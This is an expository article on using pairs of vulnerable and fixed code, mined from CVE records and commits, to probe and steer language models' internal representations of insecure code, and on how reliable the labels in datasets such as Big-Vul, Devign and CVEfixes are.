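# Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code as data for studying the internals of language models

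## What a fix pair is and why researchers want one

A fix pair is two versions of one function from a computer program, one from just before a programmer repaired a security flaw in it and one from just after. Open-source projects publish their full editing history, so anyone can collect such pairs, and the largest collections hold tens of thousands. Security researchers first gathered them to train software that detects flaws. Since about 2025, researchers have also used the pairs to study language models, which write text and code by predicting one small piece at a time. A researcher runs both versions through a model, compares the numbers the model computes for each, and tries to infer what the model represents about insecure code.

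Researchers want fix pairs because the two versions of the code are nearly the same. If a model responds differently to them, the difference has few possible causes, and the security flaw is the obvious candidate.

### Vulnerabilities and the records of them

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) page *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in code that harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" when someone exploits it. That means an outsider can read data they should not see, change data they should not change, or stop the program from working.

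Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the MITRE corporation maintains with US government sponsorship, has given disclosed vulnerabilities public identifiers such as CVE-2017-6435. Each identifier comes with a short description of the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. For many of these records, analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then tag the links by type, score the severity, list the affected products and assign a CWE, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of weakness types. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, a weakness is a general kind of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities. For example, forgetting to check whether a request for memory succeeded is a weakness that can lead to a vulnerability in version 1.12 of a particular library.

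People who collect fix pairs depend on the tags on links. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) built the VulSpot collection by following only links tagged "Patch", as most of their predecessors had. But NIST (2026), the agency that runs the NVD, announced in April that it would add details promptly only to high-priority records, because submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025. Other new records may wait a long time for a tag or a CWE.

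These records don't have to contain any code. To get the code, a researcher follows the link to the project's version control system, which stores the program's history as a series of commits. A commit is one saved change, with an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. Comparing a file across two neighbouring commits gives a diff, which marks each added line with a plus sign and each removed line with a minus sign. A fix commit repairs a vulnerability, and researchers get a fix pair from its diff.

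### One fix, line by line

Libplist is a library for reading and writing property lists, an Apple file format. Debian's *libplist security update* describes it as part of a set of tools for accessing the contents of iPhones and iPads. CVE-2017-6435 is a vulnerability in libplist's `parse_string_node` function, which reads text from a property list. According to *CVE-2017-6435* (2017), the copy of the record published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, a specially made file could cause a denial of service by corrupting memory.

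The function asks the system for a block of memory with `malloc`, then copies the text into it with `memcpy`. Sometimes `malloc` fails. It then returns NULL, a special address that means "no memory here", and the old version of the function went ahead and copied anyway. Nikias Bassen's commit *bplist* (2017) repaired this on 7 February 2017, five weeks before the CVE record appeared. Simplified and with shorter names, the diff looks like this:

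```
  buffer = malloc(size + 1);        (both sides)
+ if (buffer is NULL) {             (fixed side only)
+     release the unfinished node;
+     stop and return NULL;
+ }
  memcpy(buffer, text, size);       (both sides)
```

The rest of the function is the same on both sides, but the exact text depends on where one collects it. In the version of Bassen's *bplist* patch (2017) that the Linux distributor openSUSE packages, the header lists five inserted lines, while the diff contains four.

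The labels attached to the pair are less precise than the code. The CVE record files the flaw under CWE-119, a broad category for buffer errors, although the mistake closely resembles a much narrower type, MITRE's *CWE-690*, in which an unchecked return value leads to the use of a NULL pointer. Severity ratings also differ. Red Hat's *CVE-2017-6435* lists the company's own score of 3.3 out of 10 beside the NVD's 5. A dataset that only marks the old function "vulnerable" records neither the type of flaw nor its severity.

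The libplist fix is fairly ordinary in size. Ouchebara and Dupont found that fixes to VulSpot's C and C++ functions delete, change or insert a median of two statements, about 7.8% of the function. The libplist fix is also additive, meaning that it only inserts code, as are the fixes for 32.6% of the vulnerable functions in that set. Additive fixes make it harder to study how a model processes a flaw, because the flaw is missing code and every line of the vulnerable version also appears in the fixed one. Ouchebara and Dupont mark the `memcpy`, the existing statement that the new check protects, but the same `memcpy` is harmless once the check comes before it.

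### Holding everything else constant

Linguists call two items that differ in a single respect a minimal pair. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound, so if a listener reacts differently to them, that sound is the reason. The same logic applies to code. Suppose a researcher compared vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones and found that a model's internal numbers differed between the two groups. The vulnerable functions might come from older projects, be longer, or handle network traffic more often, and the model might be responding to any of those differences. A feature that goes along with the label like this is a confound. Comparing each function with its own repaired version removes many confounds at once. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for using pairs in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, since both versions share an author's style and a project's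 habits.

Researchers can also create pairs specifically for a study. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used a synthetic set of more than 400 pairs per programming language, each with a vulnerable snippet and its corrected version. The researchers gave the model both snippets as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question, shuffled so that the secure one came first about half the time. If the secure snippet had always come first, they could not have told whether the model was responding to its security or its position. They argue that any separation between the model's internal responses to the two answers must reflect a representation of security, because the programming language, task and surrounding file were the same for both.

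That inference is valid if security really is the only difference. With synthetic pairs the designer can at least try to arrange this, at the price of flaws that may not look much like the ones in real software. With fix pairs the flaws are real, but nobody designed the experiment. Programmers commit changes for their own reasons, and a fix commit may be tangled, which means that it mixes the repair with unrelated edits. So a fix pair only approximates a minimal pair, and it does so under three conditions:

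- The vulnerable side really contains the flaw.
- The fixed side does not.
- Nothing else of consequence changed between them.

Audits of the mined datasets have found that these conditions often fail. Even the simple libplist example shows that they need interpretation. NVD's *CVE-2017-6436 Detail* describes a different flaw, a memory allocation error, in the same function of the same version. A version of `parse_string_node` can therefore be free of one flaw and still have the other, so "fixed" has to mean "fixed with respect to this CVE". The requirement that nothing else changed is even harder to meet, because the repair itself changes other properties of the code. The added check makes the function longer and adds another exit and another mention of NULL. A model could tell the two versions apart by any of these differences without representing danger at all.

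### Hidden states, probes and a direction

A language model splits its input into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight open models that Melo and colleagues studied, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. To get one vector for a whole function, the researchers took either the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens.

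In models of this kind, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two versions in a pair have identical hidden states up to the first edit. In the libplist pair, for example, the hidden states for the `malloc` line are the same in both versions. After the edit, the hidden states have to differ simply because the text does, so a difference within one pair is not evidence of anything. A difference is interesting if it recurs across pairs, so that a pattern learned from some fixes also holds for fixes that weren't used to learn it.

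A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such a pattern. It takes a hidden state $h$ and predicts a label, here "vulnerable" or "fixed". A linear probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "vulnerable" if the total exceeds zero, that is, if $w \cdot h + b > 0$. Training finds good values for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Melo and colleagues argue that a probe more powerful than a linear one makes the result harder to interpret. It might combine many weak, scattered signals into an answer that the model never assembled, or memorise its training examples. If a linear probe succeeds on new code, the information was there in an easily accessible form, but if it fails, the information may still be there in a more convoluted form. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains both linear probes and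 small neural networks to cover both possibilities. Its probes take the hidden state at the last token of a prompt and predict whether the code that the model is about to write will work, and whether it will be both working and secure.

With pairs there is an even simpler tool, which needs no classifier. At a given layer, average the hidden states of all the vulnerable sides to get $\bar{v}$, and those of all the fixed sides to get $\bar{s}$. Subtract, and scale the result to length one:

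$$\hat{d} = \frac{\bar{v} - \bar{s}}{\lVert \bar{v} - \bar{s} \rVert}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. It points from "typical fixed code" towards "typical vulnerable code". For $n$ pairs, the difference between the averages equals the average of the differences:

$$\bar{v} - \bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - s_i)$$

On the right-hand side, a project's style or a function's purpose cancels to the extent that it contributes equally to $v_i$ and $s_i$. Quirks of individual patches tend to average out over many pairs. Whatever most patches have in common remains, even if it is unrelated to security. If fixes usually add checks, then "has fewer checks" is part of $\hat{d}$, whether or not the model associates checks with safety. Melo and colleagues concede that their own direction may partly capture code change in general.

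The first use of the direction is to rank the two versions of the code in each pair. The product $h \cdot \hat{d}$ gives any piece of code a score, and a pair is ranked correctly if its vulnerable version scores higher, that is, if $(v_i - s_i) \cdot \hat{d} > 0$. The within-pair ranking accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which would be 50% by guessing.

A direction can rank the two sides of most pairs correctly and still fail to show whether a single function is vulnerable. Suppose the vulnerable side scores 5.2 and the fixed side 5.0 in one pair, and the scores are 2.1 and 1.9 in another. The direction ranks both pairs correctly, but no cut-off separates vulnerable code from fixed code, because any cut-off low enough to flag the 2.1 also flags the 5.0. In all eight models that Melo and colleagues studied, the direction ordered most pairs correctly, while probes that had to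 label single functions did far worse. The ranking could help someone reviewing a proposed change, who has both versions, but not someone scanning a program for unknown flaws, who has only one.

The same direction can also steer a model. While the model writes code, a researcher subtracts $\alpha\hat{d}$ from its hidden states at some layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This pushes the computation towards fixed code, and adding $\alpha\hat{d}$ pushes it towards vulnerable code. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. Melo and colleagues left steering to future work, but *Security-by-Design* extracts representations from contrasting code so that they can be used for steering.

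### Present, used, shown

Steering changes the model's computation while ranking does not, so the two methods give evidence about different things.

Probes and rankings test whether the information is present in the hidden states. A good score on unseen pairs means that an outside observer can extract something that correlates with the label, but the model may not use it.

A model may not use every signal that a probe can find in it. To test whether it uses one, researchers have to change something inside the model and watch the output. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) explicitly separates finding a signal from testing its use. It uses linear probes to find where a model distinguishes safe from vulnerable code, then disables individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, to find which of them drive insecure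 output.

Researchers can test whether a model's answers distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code by asking it directly. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), the prompt contains a description of a CWE, a few labelled examples and a question about whether the next piece of code has that weakness. Probes trained on the model's hidden states in the same paper did better when the prompt included the labelled examples. The information in the hidden states therefore depends partly on the text that the model processed before the code.

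The answers can differ for a single pair. A probe might rank the two versions of `parse_string_node` correctly while the model labels both safe when prompted. The same model might always include the NULL check when it writes such a function itself, or always omit it.

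## Mining advisories and commits for pairs, from 2019 onward

Collecting the libplist pair by hand takes a few minutes. Programs build collections of thousands of pairs by repeating the same steps for every vulnerability record they can use. Most of these programs work the same way except in how they find the fix commits.

### The recipe and its assumptions

Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021) published both the *CVEfixes* dataset and the program that builds it, so readers can see every step of their method and the assumption each step relies on.

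1. Download the vulnerability records. The CVEfixes program fetches every CVE record in the NVD and drops the ones without a link to a fix. Anyone who generalises from the result assumes that flaws with a link resemble flaws without one.
2. Follow each link to a commit. The program handles GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which host more than 80% of the linked fixes, and skips other servers. It takes the linked commit to be the fix, and the whole fix. Bhandari and colleagues warn that such a commit may leave part of the vulnerability in place, or be tangled.
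3. Copy every changed file as it stood before and after the commit. This only works if the repository still exists, and some owners have deleted, renamed or moved theirs. It also treats every changed file as part of the repair. When Reis and Abreu (2021), in *A ground-truth dataset of real security patches*, sorted the files changed by 8,057 security commits, 77% were code, 20% were tests and the rest were changelogs and readme files.
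4. Split the files into functions. A parser has to work out where each function starts and ends, and parsers make mistakes. *MegaVul* (2024) reports incomplete functions and functions wrongly merged together in Big-Vul, a collection from 2020. Working function by function also assumes that the flaw fits inside one function. Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021), in *D2A*, object that in many cases the function doesn't even include the root cause of the bug.
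5. Match the old and new versions of each function. CVEfixes stores the versions separately, each with the function's name, its parameters and a flag for "before" or "after", so a researcher who wants pairs has to join them up. Joining by name assumes that the programmer didn't rename the function or move its code elsewhere. A function that the fix adds has no old version and drops out.
6. Label the old version vulnerable and the new one safe. This assumes that every function the commit touched was vulnerable, which Zheng and colleagues say is often untrue. It also assumes that nothing else is wrong with the new version, although a function can have a second flaw, as libplist's `parse_string_node` did.

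The labelling step causes the most errors when a commit is large. The first release of CVEfixes lists 50,322 functions for 5,495 commits, or about nine per commit, and a few projects account for most of them. GeniXCMS, a web content management system, supplies 14,235 of the functions, more than three times as many as the Linux kernel, even though it has at most 40 of the vulnerabilities in the dataset and Linux has 973. It's hard to believe that thousands of its functions each contained a flaw. GeniXCMS could contribute more than a quarter of the weight in a difference-of-means direction computed over the whole release.

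### Five ways to find a fix commit

The slowest way to collect pairs is to have experts search for the fixes by hand. Security researchers at the software company SAP began doing this in 2014 to supply data for a tool that checks SAP's products for vulnerable open-source components. They monitored the NVD and more than 50 project websites, read each new disclosure and searched the project's repository for the fix. Ponta, Plate and colleagues (2019) released the data for Java in *A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software*: 624 vulnerabilities in 205 projects, with 1,282 fix commits. They estimate that over 70% of these vulnerabilities had no link to a repository in the NVD, so a program that only followed links would have missed most of them. Another 29 had no CVE identifier.

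In the same year, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, searched the commit messages of four large C projects (the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg) for security-related keywords such as "DoS" and "injection", and kept the 48,687 commits that matched. Four security researchers reviewed these in two rounds, spending 600 hours in total, and judged 23,355 to be vulnerability fixes. The keywords alone would have been wrong about half the time. The researchers spent an average of about 44 seconds per commit across both rounds, which is a short time for deciding whether a change repairs a security flaw.

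Devign's vulnerable functions are the old versions from commits that fixed a vulnerability, and its safe functions are the old versions from commits that didn't, so it contains no fix pairs. A probe that uses Devign is trained on unrelated functions, with all the confounds that pairs are supposed to remove.

Zheng and colleagues, at IBM, used a static analyser, a program that reads code without running it and reports possible bugs. Most such reports are false alarms. When eight developers checked 166 security-related reports about the cryptography library OpenSSL, only 13 turned out to be real. D2A uses the project's history to filter them. It runs an analyser called Infer on the code before a bug-fixing commit and again on the code after it, and keeps the reports that disappear:

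$$I_{\text{fixed}} = I_{\text{before}} \setminus I_{\text{after}}$$

A report can also disappear because Infer is inconsistent, so D2A rejects any report that reappears in a later version, and any report about code that the commit didn't touch. This attaches the label to a specific bug and location, whereas the standard recipe labels everything the commit changed. The method is slow, because Infer is more consistent when it does one thing at a time, and in that mode a single before-and-after comparison of FFmpeg took 12 hours. From 11,846 commits in six projects, Zheng and colleagues got 18,653 likely bugs, each with a fixed counterpart. The method can only find the kinds of bugs that Infer detects, and when the researchers checked 57 examples, only 53% of the labels were correct.

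Following links from CVE records requires no experts or analyser, and it reaches far more projects. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) built Big-Vul this way in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*. A year later, CVEfixes extended the approach from C and C++ to 27 programming languages. Its collection program is public, so anyone can rerun it to add new records. A run took up to 15 hours in 2021. Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2024) released their own update in July 2024. Reis and Abreu got their 8,057 commits by merging the SAP data and Big-Vul with two other sources.

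If a record has no link, a program can try to guess the commit. Dunlap, Enck and colleagues (2023), in *VFCFinder*, did this for GitHub's advisory database, where 63% of advisories had no link to a patch at the end of 2022. An advisory often states which release fixed the flaw, so VFCFinder only considers the commits between that release and the one before it, typically about 15. It ranks them on five features:

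- how likely the commit is to fix any vulnerability, according to a language model trained for the purpose
- whether the type of flaw matches the advisory
- how closely the commit message resembles the advisory's text
- how late the commit comes before the release
- whether the message contains the advisory's identifier.

VFCFinder ranked the right commit first for 80.0% of advisories and in the top five for 96.6%. Dunlap and colleagues then used it to submit more than 300 missing links, all of which GitHub accepted. An earlier tool, VCMatch, ranked the right commit first for only 44.0% on the same data, compared with 89.6% on its own ten projects. Dunlap and colleagues point out that those projects have strict contribution rules. FFmpeg, for example, requires a summary of the bug in the commit message. A tool tuned on such projects does badly on the many that have no rules. VFCFinder needs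 the repository and the fixed version as input, but about 42% of GitHub's advisories don't link to a repository.

| Work | How it finds fixes | Projects | Size | Old and new code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponta and colleagues | Experts search by hand | 205 | 624 vulnerabilities, 1,282 commits | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues (Devign) | Keywords, then manual review | 4 | 23,355 fix commits | Old only |
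| Fan and colleagues (Big-Vul) | Links in CVE records | 348 | 3,754 vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues (D2A) | Static analysis before and after | 6 | 18,653 likely bugs | Yes |
| Bhandari and colleagues (CVEfixes, first release) | Links in CVE records | 1,754 | 5,365 vulnerabilities, 5,495 commits | Yes |
| Dunlap and colleagues (VFCFinder) | Trained ranking of commits | 2,138 | Over 300 links added to advisories | Links only |

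### Why links are the bottleneck

Following links works only if someone has recorded which commit fixed which flaw, and most records lack this information. For *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 235,341 NVD records up to late March 2024. Only 15,732 of them, or 6.7%, had a link to a Git repository with the "Patch" tag. Another 2,813 had a Git link without the tag, and the other 216,796 had no Git link.

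Three research engineers then looked for the fixes by hand in samples of 339 to 384 records per group, with a limit of 20 minutes per record. They found a fix for 98.4% of the records with a tagged Git link, and most of the failures were due to dead links. The rate was 87% to 89% for records with an untagged Git link. Without a Git link, it fell to between 14% and 17% if some other link had the "Patch" tag and between 8% and 10% if none did.

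When the engineers did succeed without a Git link, they mostly did so by clicking through the pages that the NVD record pointed to. About a fifth of these successes came from searching the project's own history. For example, CVE-2020-28364 is a cross-site scripting flaw (one that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser) in the web interface of the tool Locust. An engineer found Locust's repository, searched for commit messages about cross-site scripting and found one containing "XSS". The commit changed the right file and was made 18 days before the CVE record appeared. This kind of search takes judgement as well as time, because another commit mentioning "XSS" could easily have fixed a different problem.

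The automated search did much worse than the engineers on the same kind of record. A crawler followed links up to two pages deep and kept any commit whose repository matched the affected product. It found candidates for 1,815 of the 216,796 records without a Git link, or 0.8%, while the engineers had found fixes for roughly a tenth of their samples. Nguyen and colleagues also searched six other security databases, which had links for 18,985 records, but the NVD had already led to a fix for 14,375 of those.

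The remaining option was to search the repositories directly. Nguyen and colleagues compared two tools on records published after March 2024, too late for either tool's developers to have seen them. SAP's Prospector, which uses hand-written rules, ranked the right commit first 76% of the time, compared with 22% for PatchFinder, which uses a trained neural network. The test was fairly favourable to Prospector, because one of its rules favours commits that an advisory mentions, and every record in the test had a tagged link to a fix. On 99,345 harder records, where the researchers knew the repository but had no such link, Prospector gave a confident answer for only 2,795. In a sample of those answers, 73% of the commits were real fixes.

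All the methods together matched 26,710 records, 11.3% of the database, to 37,441 commits. By the researchers' own checks, about 86% of those commits are correct, so roughly one in seven does not fix the flaw it is matched to. Pairs built from these commits will contain that error, in addition to the problems with splitting and labelling functions.

Many NVD records concern commercial software whose code is not public, which helps explain why 88.7% have no match. If the engineers' success rates held for the whole database, 20 minutes of skilled work on every record would find fixes for about 17% of them, which is a rough ceiling. That is more than the 11.3% with a match, but it would take tens of thousands of hours.

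Language models could take over some of the checking. Nguyen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, on 200 candidate commits. It accepted 72 of the 100 real fixes and rejected 89 of the 100 false candidates, taking about 18 seconds per commit. Some of the real fixes it missed had vague commit messages, and for others the evidence was in a bug report that the model wasn't given.

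Having a Git link matters more than whether that link is tagged "Patch". In the checked samples, 97% of the commits behind tagged links were real fixes, compared with 84% behind untagged ones. Collections that follow only tagged links, such as VulSpot, therefore miss usable fixes, and they may miss more under NIST's new priorities.

### Several commits for one flaw

The recipe assumes that one commit fixes each vulnerability. In the SAP data, this holds for 364 of the 624 vulnerabilities. The others took two or more commits, and one, CVE-2015-5348, took 23.

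Ponta and colleagues give two reasons why one flaw can have several fixing commits. First, programmers sometimes repair a flaw in stages, so the fix is complete only when all the commits are applied. A program that treats each commit separately will label the code safe after the first stage, while the flaw is still partly there. Second, programmers backport fixes, which means they apply them again to older versions of the software that people still use. The web server Apache Tomcat, for example, appears in the SAP data as five repositories, four of them for particular older versions. Backports produce identical or nearly identical pairs, and removing the identical commits cut the SAP collection from 1,282 commits to 862. If near-copies end up in both the training and the test data, a detector can score well by memorizing them.

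A backported fix can differ from the original. Dunlap and colleagues describe a flaw in parse-server, a framework for running the server side of apps, where the fix for the older version needed more changes than the fix for the newer one. They also found that 96% of the GitHub advisories with a fix list just one commit, whereas SAP's experts found several commits for 42% of the vulnerabilities in their set. The two sets cover different projects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that advisories leave out many commits. A program that collects only the listed commits would miss these.

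### Silent fixes

Open-source projects fix flaws in public, where attackers can read the commits. Ponta and colleagues note that between the fix and the next release, anyone can see the flaw, but users have no fixed version to install. Some developers therefore don't mention security in the commit message. Others write poor messages. The fix for CVE-2022-24728, a flaw in the text editor CKEditor 4 that could let an attacker run JavaScript, had the commit message "Code refactoring". When ranking the 78 commits between two releases by how likely each was to be the fix, VCMatch placed it 38th and VFCFinder placed it third.

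That flaw at least had an advisory to match the commit to. If a project fixes a flaw and nobody requests a CVE, the standard method has nothing to start from, and a keyword search like Devign's also misses the fix if the commit message is vague. The mined pairs therefore over-represent flaws that someone reported, catalogued and linked.

Silent fixes can also end up among the examples of ordinary changes. Reis and Abreu collected 110,161 random commits as examples of changes unrelated to security, using word fragments such as "secur", "cve" and "vuln" to filter out security fixes. A fix labelled "Code refactoring" would pass that filter.

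### The scale in 2026

The largest current collection is *MoreFixes*, first released by Akhoundali, Nouri and colleagues (2024), which has overtaken the collections from 2019 to 2021 in size. It draws on the NVD and GitHub's advisory database, uses a modified version of Prospector to search repositories for fixes, and stores the results in a format based on that of CVEfixes. Nguyen and colleagues count 26,617 vulnerabilities and 31,883 commits in the original version. The third version, *MoreFixes* (2026), came out on 15 June 2026 and covers CVE records up to 2 June. It has 33,573 vulnerabilities and 40,802 commits from 7,621 GitHub projects. That is about six times as many vulnerabilities as the first release of CVEfixes had.

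Some of that growth comes from searching for commits when a record doesn't link to one, and commits found this way are less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues criticize MoreFixes for this, citing Prospector's 73% figure on records without a tagged link. That figure isn't an error rate for MoreFixes as a whole, because MoreFixes uses its own version of the tool and also includes many vulnerabilities with a direct link. But MoreFixes, much like CVEfixes, records the functions that each commit changed, and a researcher who turns them into pairs still has to assume that every function was vulnerable before the commit and safe after it.

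## Audits of the labels, 2020 to 2025

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) raised early doubts about mined vulnerability data. It found that detectors lost more than half of their reported performance on real code, and that many had learned features unrelated to security. Checking the labels themselves is slower, because an expert has to read the commit, the function and any vulnerability record. Four teams have done so since 2023, each checking at most 100 functions per dataset.

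### Four checks by hand

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, drew 70 functions marked vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the three researchers, each with two to five years of security experience, judged every function independently and then discussed their disagreements. They read the fix commit and any information supplied with it, such as the CVE description for Big-Vul or the static analyser's report for D2A. They accepted a label if the changed lines were functionally connected to the reported flaw, without assessing whether anyone could exploit it.

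By this test, 80% of the labels were correct in Devign, 54% in Big-Vul and 29% in D2A. The fourth dataset, Juliet, had no label errors, but it consists of artificial programs generated from known flaws.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller check when they released *DiverseVul*, a collection of 18,945 vulnerable functions that they labelled by the standard recipe. They read 50 functions from it and 50 from a pool of three older collections (Big-Vul, CVEfixes and the similar CrossVul). Their test was stricter because the flaw had to lie within the function being read. They judged 60% of the DiverseVul labels correct and 36% of those in the pool. Within the pool, the figure was 52% for CVEfixes, 48% for CrossVul and 25% for Big-Vul.

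These last three figures come from very few functions. The percentages for Big-Vul are consistent with a sample of 32 functions, 8 of them correctly labeled, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 42%.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the earlier paper's figures for Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, so it does not independently confirm them. Its new checks covered datasets that had some manual labelling. Three judges, one of them a senior security expert, voted on 50 functions from each dataset. They found that 24% of the vulnerable labels were correct in Devign and 36% in VulnPatchPairs, a set of pairs derived from Devign. They found 94% correct in SVEN, a much smaller set whose creators labelled the functions by hand.

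*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) has the largest samples. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 100 functions marked vulnerable from each of Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. They worked independently, with a limit of 15 minutes per function, and agreed on 82% before discussing the rest. They confirmed 39% of the labels in Big-Vul, 47% in Devign and 65% in DiverseVul.

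| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54% | 25% | | 39% |
| CVEfixes | | 52% | | |
| D2A | 29% | | | |
| Devign | 80% | | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | | 60% | | 65% |

All of these percentages are shares of functions marked vulnerable. None of the four teams measured how often the fixed side of a pair is free of the flaw, which would be hard because no test can prove that code is safe. Croft and colleagues found a few identical functions in Big-Vul with opposite labels. Big-Vul labels a function safe if the commit changed its file but not the function itself, and in these cases somebody later reported a flaw in the function. Croft and colleagues suspect that many more flaws remain undiscovered in the code labeled safe.

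### Why audits of Devign disagree

The three figures for Devign are 80%, 47% and 24%. Each comes from a sample of 50 to 100 functions, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction, but that isn't nearly enough to explain the range.

Part of the gap comes from the rules the judges followed. Suppose one function copies data into a buffer without checking its length, a second function calls the first, and the fix commit changes both. Croft and colleagues were unsure whether the caller should count as vulnerable, so they marked such cases as correct, along with others they couldn't settle. Risse and colleagues counted only the copying function as vulnerable, because repairing it makes the caller harmless. Ding and colleagues also rejected the caller, along with any function whose flaw was spread over several functions.

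Risse and colleagues mention the treatment of callers as one reason for their lower figure. They also mistakenly suggest that Croft and colleagues audited all functions, including the safe ones, whose labels are more often right. Croft and colleagues stated that they checked only functions marked vulnerable.

The judges also disagreed about whether commits fixed vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues found 14 label errors among 70 Devign functions and attributed 5 of them (36%) to commits that didn't fix a vulnerability. Risse and colleagues attributed errors in 27 out of 100 functions to the same cause. Different rules about callers can't explain that difference. Devign's commits come from a search of commit messages, so a judge often has no CVE record to consult. A commit that stops a crash is a security fix only if an attacker could have triggered the crash, and two careful readers may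 well disagree about that. Ding and colleagues concluded that many of Devign's commits fix no security flaw, although Zhou and colleagues' reviewers had approved them.

The label accuracy of a dataset depends on how accuracy is defined. Stricter definitions are more relevant to a study of hidden states, because a model that reads only one function can't represent a flaw that lies in another, even if the two are closely connected.

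### How labels go wrong

The audits name and group the errors differently, but most fall into one of these kinds:

- *The commit was not a security fix.* Le and Babar (2024), in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, describe an FFmpeg commit that D2A lists as a fix. It redefined some variables as coordinates instead of video offsets, to make the code more intuitive.
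- *The commit was tangled.* In another of their examples, an OpenSSL commit repaired an out-of-memory flaw and also removed some duplicate code from a different file. The standard recipe marks the code in both places as vulnerable.
- *The function changed only because another did.* To fix a buffer overflow, a programmer may add a parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls the repaired one then has to pass the size, and Risse and colleagues found many such callers marked vulnerable.
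- *The edit was clean-up.* In a Chromium commit that Croft and colleagues cite, the flaw arose where a read-only setting was true. The programmer also replaced the harmless false values with a null pointer, to avoid confusion.

Chen and colleagues also found that 10% of their DiverseVul sample involved flaws that span several functions, so that no single function looks vulnerable on its own. In another 4%, the commit had changed only whitespace in the function.

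The mix of errors in a dataset depends on how its commits were found. In Devign, 27 of the 50 errors that Risse and colleagues found came from commits that weren't vulnerability fixes. In DiverseVul, only 1 of the 35 errors did, and 23 were functions that changed as a consequence of the real repair. Croft and colleagues found no errors from clean-up or unrelated edits in D2A, because its analyser points to a specific location. However, most of D2A's commits weren't vulnerability fixes, and most of the analyser's warnings were false alarms.

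Big-Vul has errors at both stages. Chromium supplies 36% of its vulnerable functions, and Croft and colleagues found that most of the Chromium vulnerability reports led to the wrong commit, because Chromium isn't natively hosted on GitHub.

These errors carry over to any direction computed from the pairs. If a share $p$ of the pairs has correct labels, the average difference between the two sides is

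$$\bar{v} - \bar{s} = p\,m_{\text{real}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $m_{\text{real}}$ is the average difference over the correctly labelled pairs and $m_{\text{wrong}}$ the average over the others. At the 25% that Chen and colleagues found for Big-Vul, three quarters of the pairs would contribute something other than the repair of a flaw in that function.

Label errors also limit the score of a direction that responds only to flaws. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs are labelled correctly, such a direction would rank those pairs perfectly and the rest at chance, so its expected within-pair ranking accuracy would be $p + (1-p)/2$. That is 62.5% for $p = 25\%$, and 80% for the 60% found in DiverseVul. A much higher score would suggest that the direction also responds to something that mislabelled patches share with real fixes, such as added lines. The true limit is slightly higher if some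 of the functions rejected as mislabelled contain part of a flaw.

### Tangling, line by line

A pair can have the right label and still be a poor minimal pair. If a commit repairs a vulnerable function and also renames three variables in it, an auditor will mark the label correct. Finding out how much of a commit belongs to the repair requires reading it line by line.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) offered co-authorship of *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* to people who labelled at least 200 commits and helped to review the paper, and 64 participants labelled data. Four people labelled every changed line in the fixes for 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects, 289,904 lines in all. They labelled each line as repair, test, documentation, whitespace, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or unrelated improvement. A label counted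 if at least three people agreed on it.

The researchers estimate that only 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits repair the bug. Most of the other changes don't cause problems for people collecting functions. Tests accounted for 40% of the changed lines, and a program can usually recognise test files by their names and folders. In production code, the part that users run, the researchers estimate that 66% to 87% of changes repair the bug.

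Those ranges describe the typical commit. When Herbold and colleagues pooled the changed production lines from all the commits, only 49% were part of a repair. Documentation made up 22%, and the labellers couldn't agree on 14%, usually because they disagreed about whether an edit belonged to the fix. The pooled share of repair lines is lower than the typical commit's because a minority of messy commits contributes a disproportionate number of lines. A dataset that takes every changed function also gives large commits more weight, so 49% may be the better guide for mined pairs.

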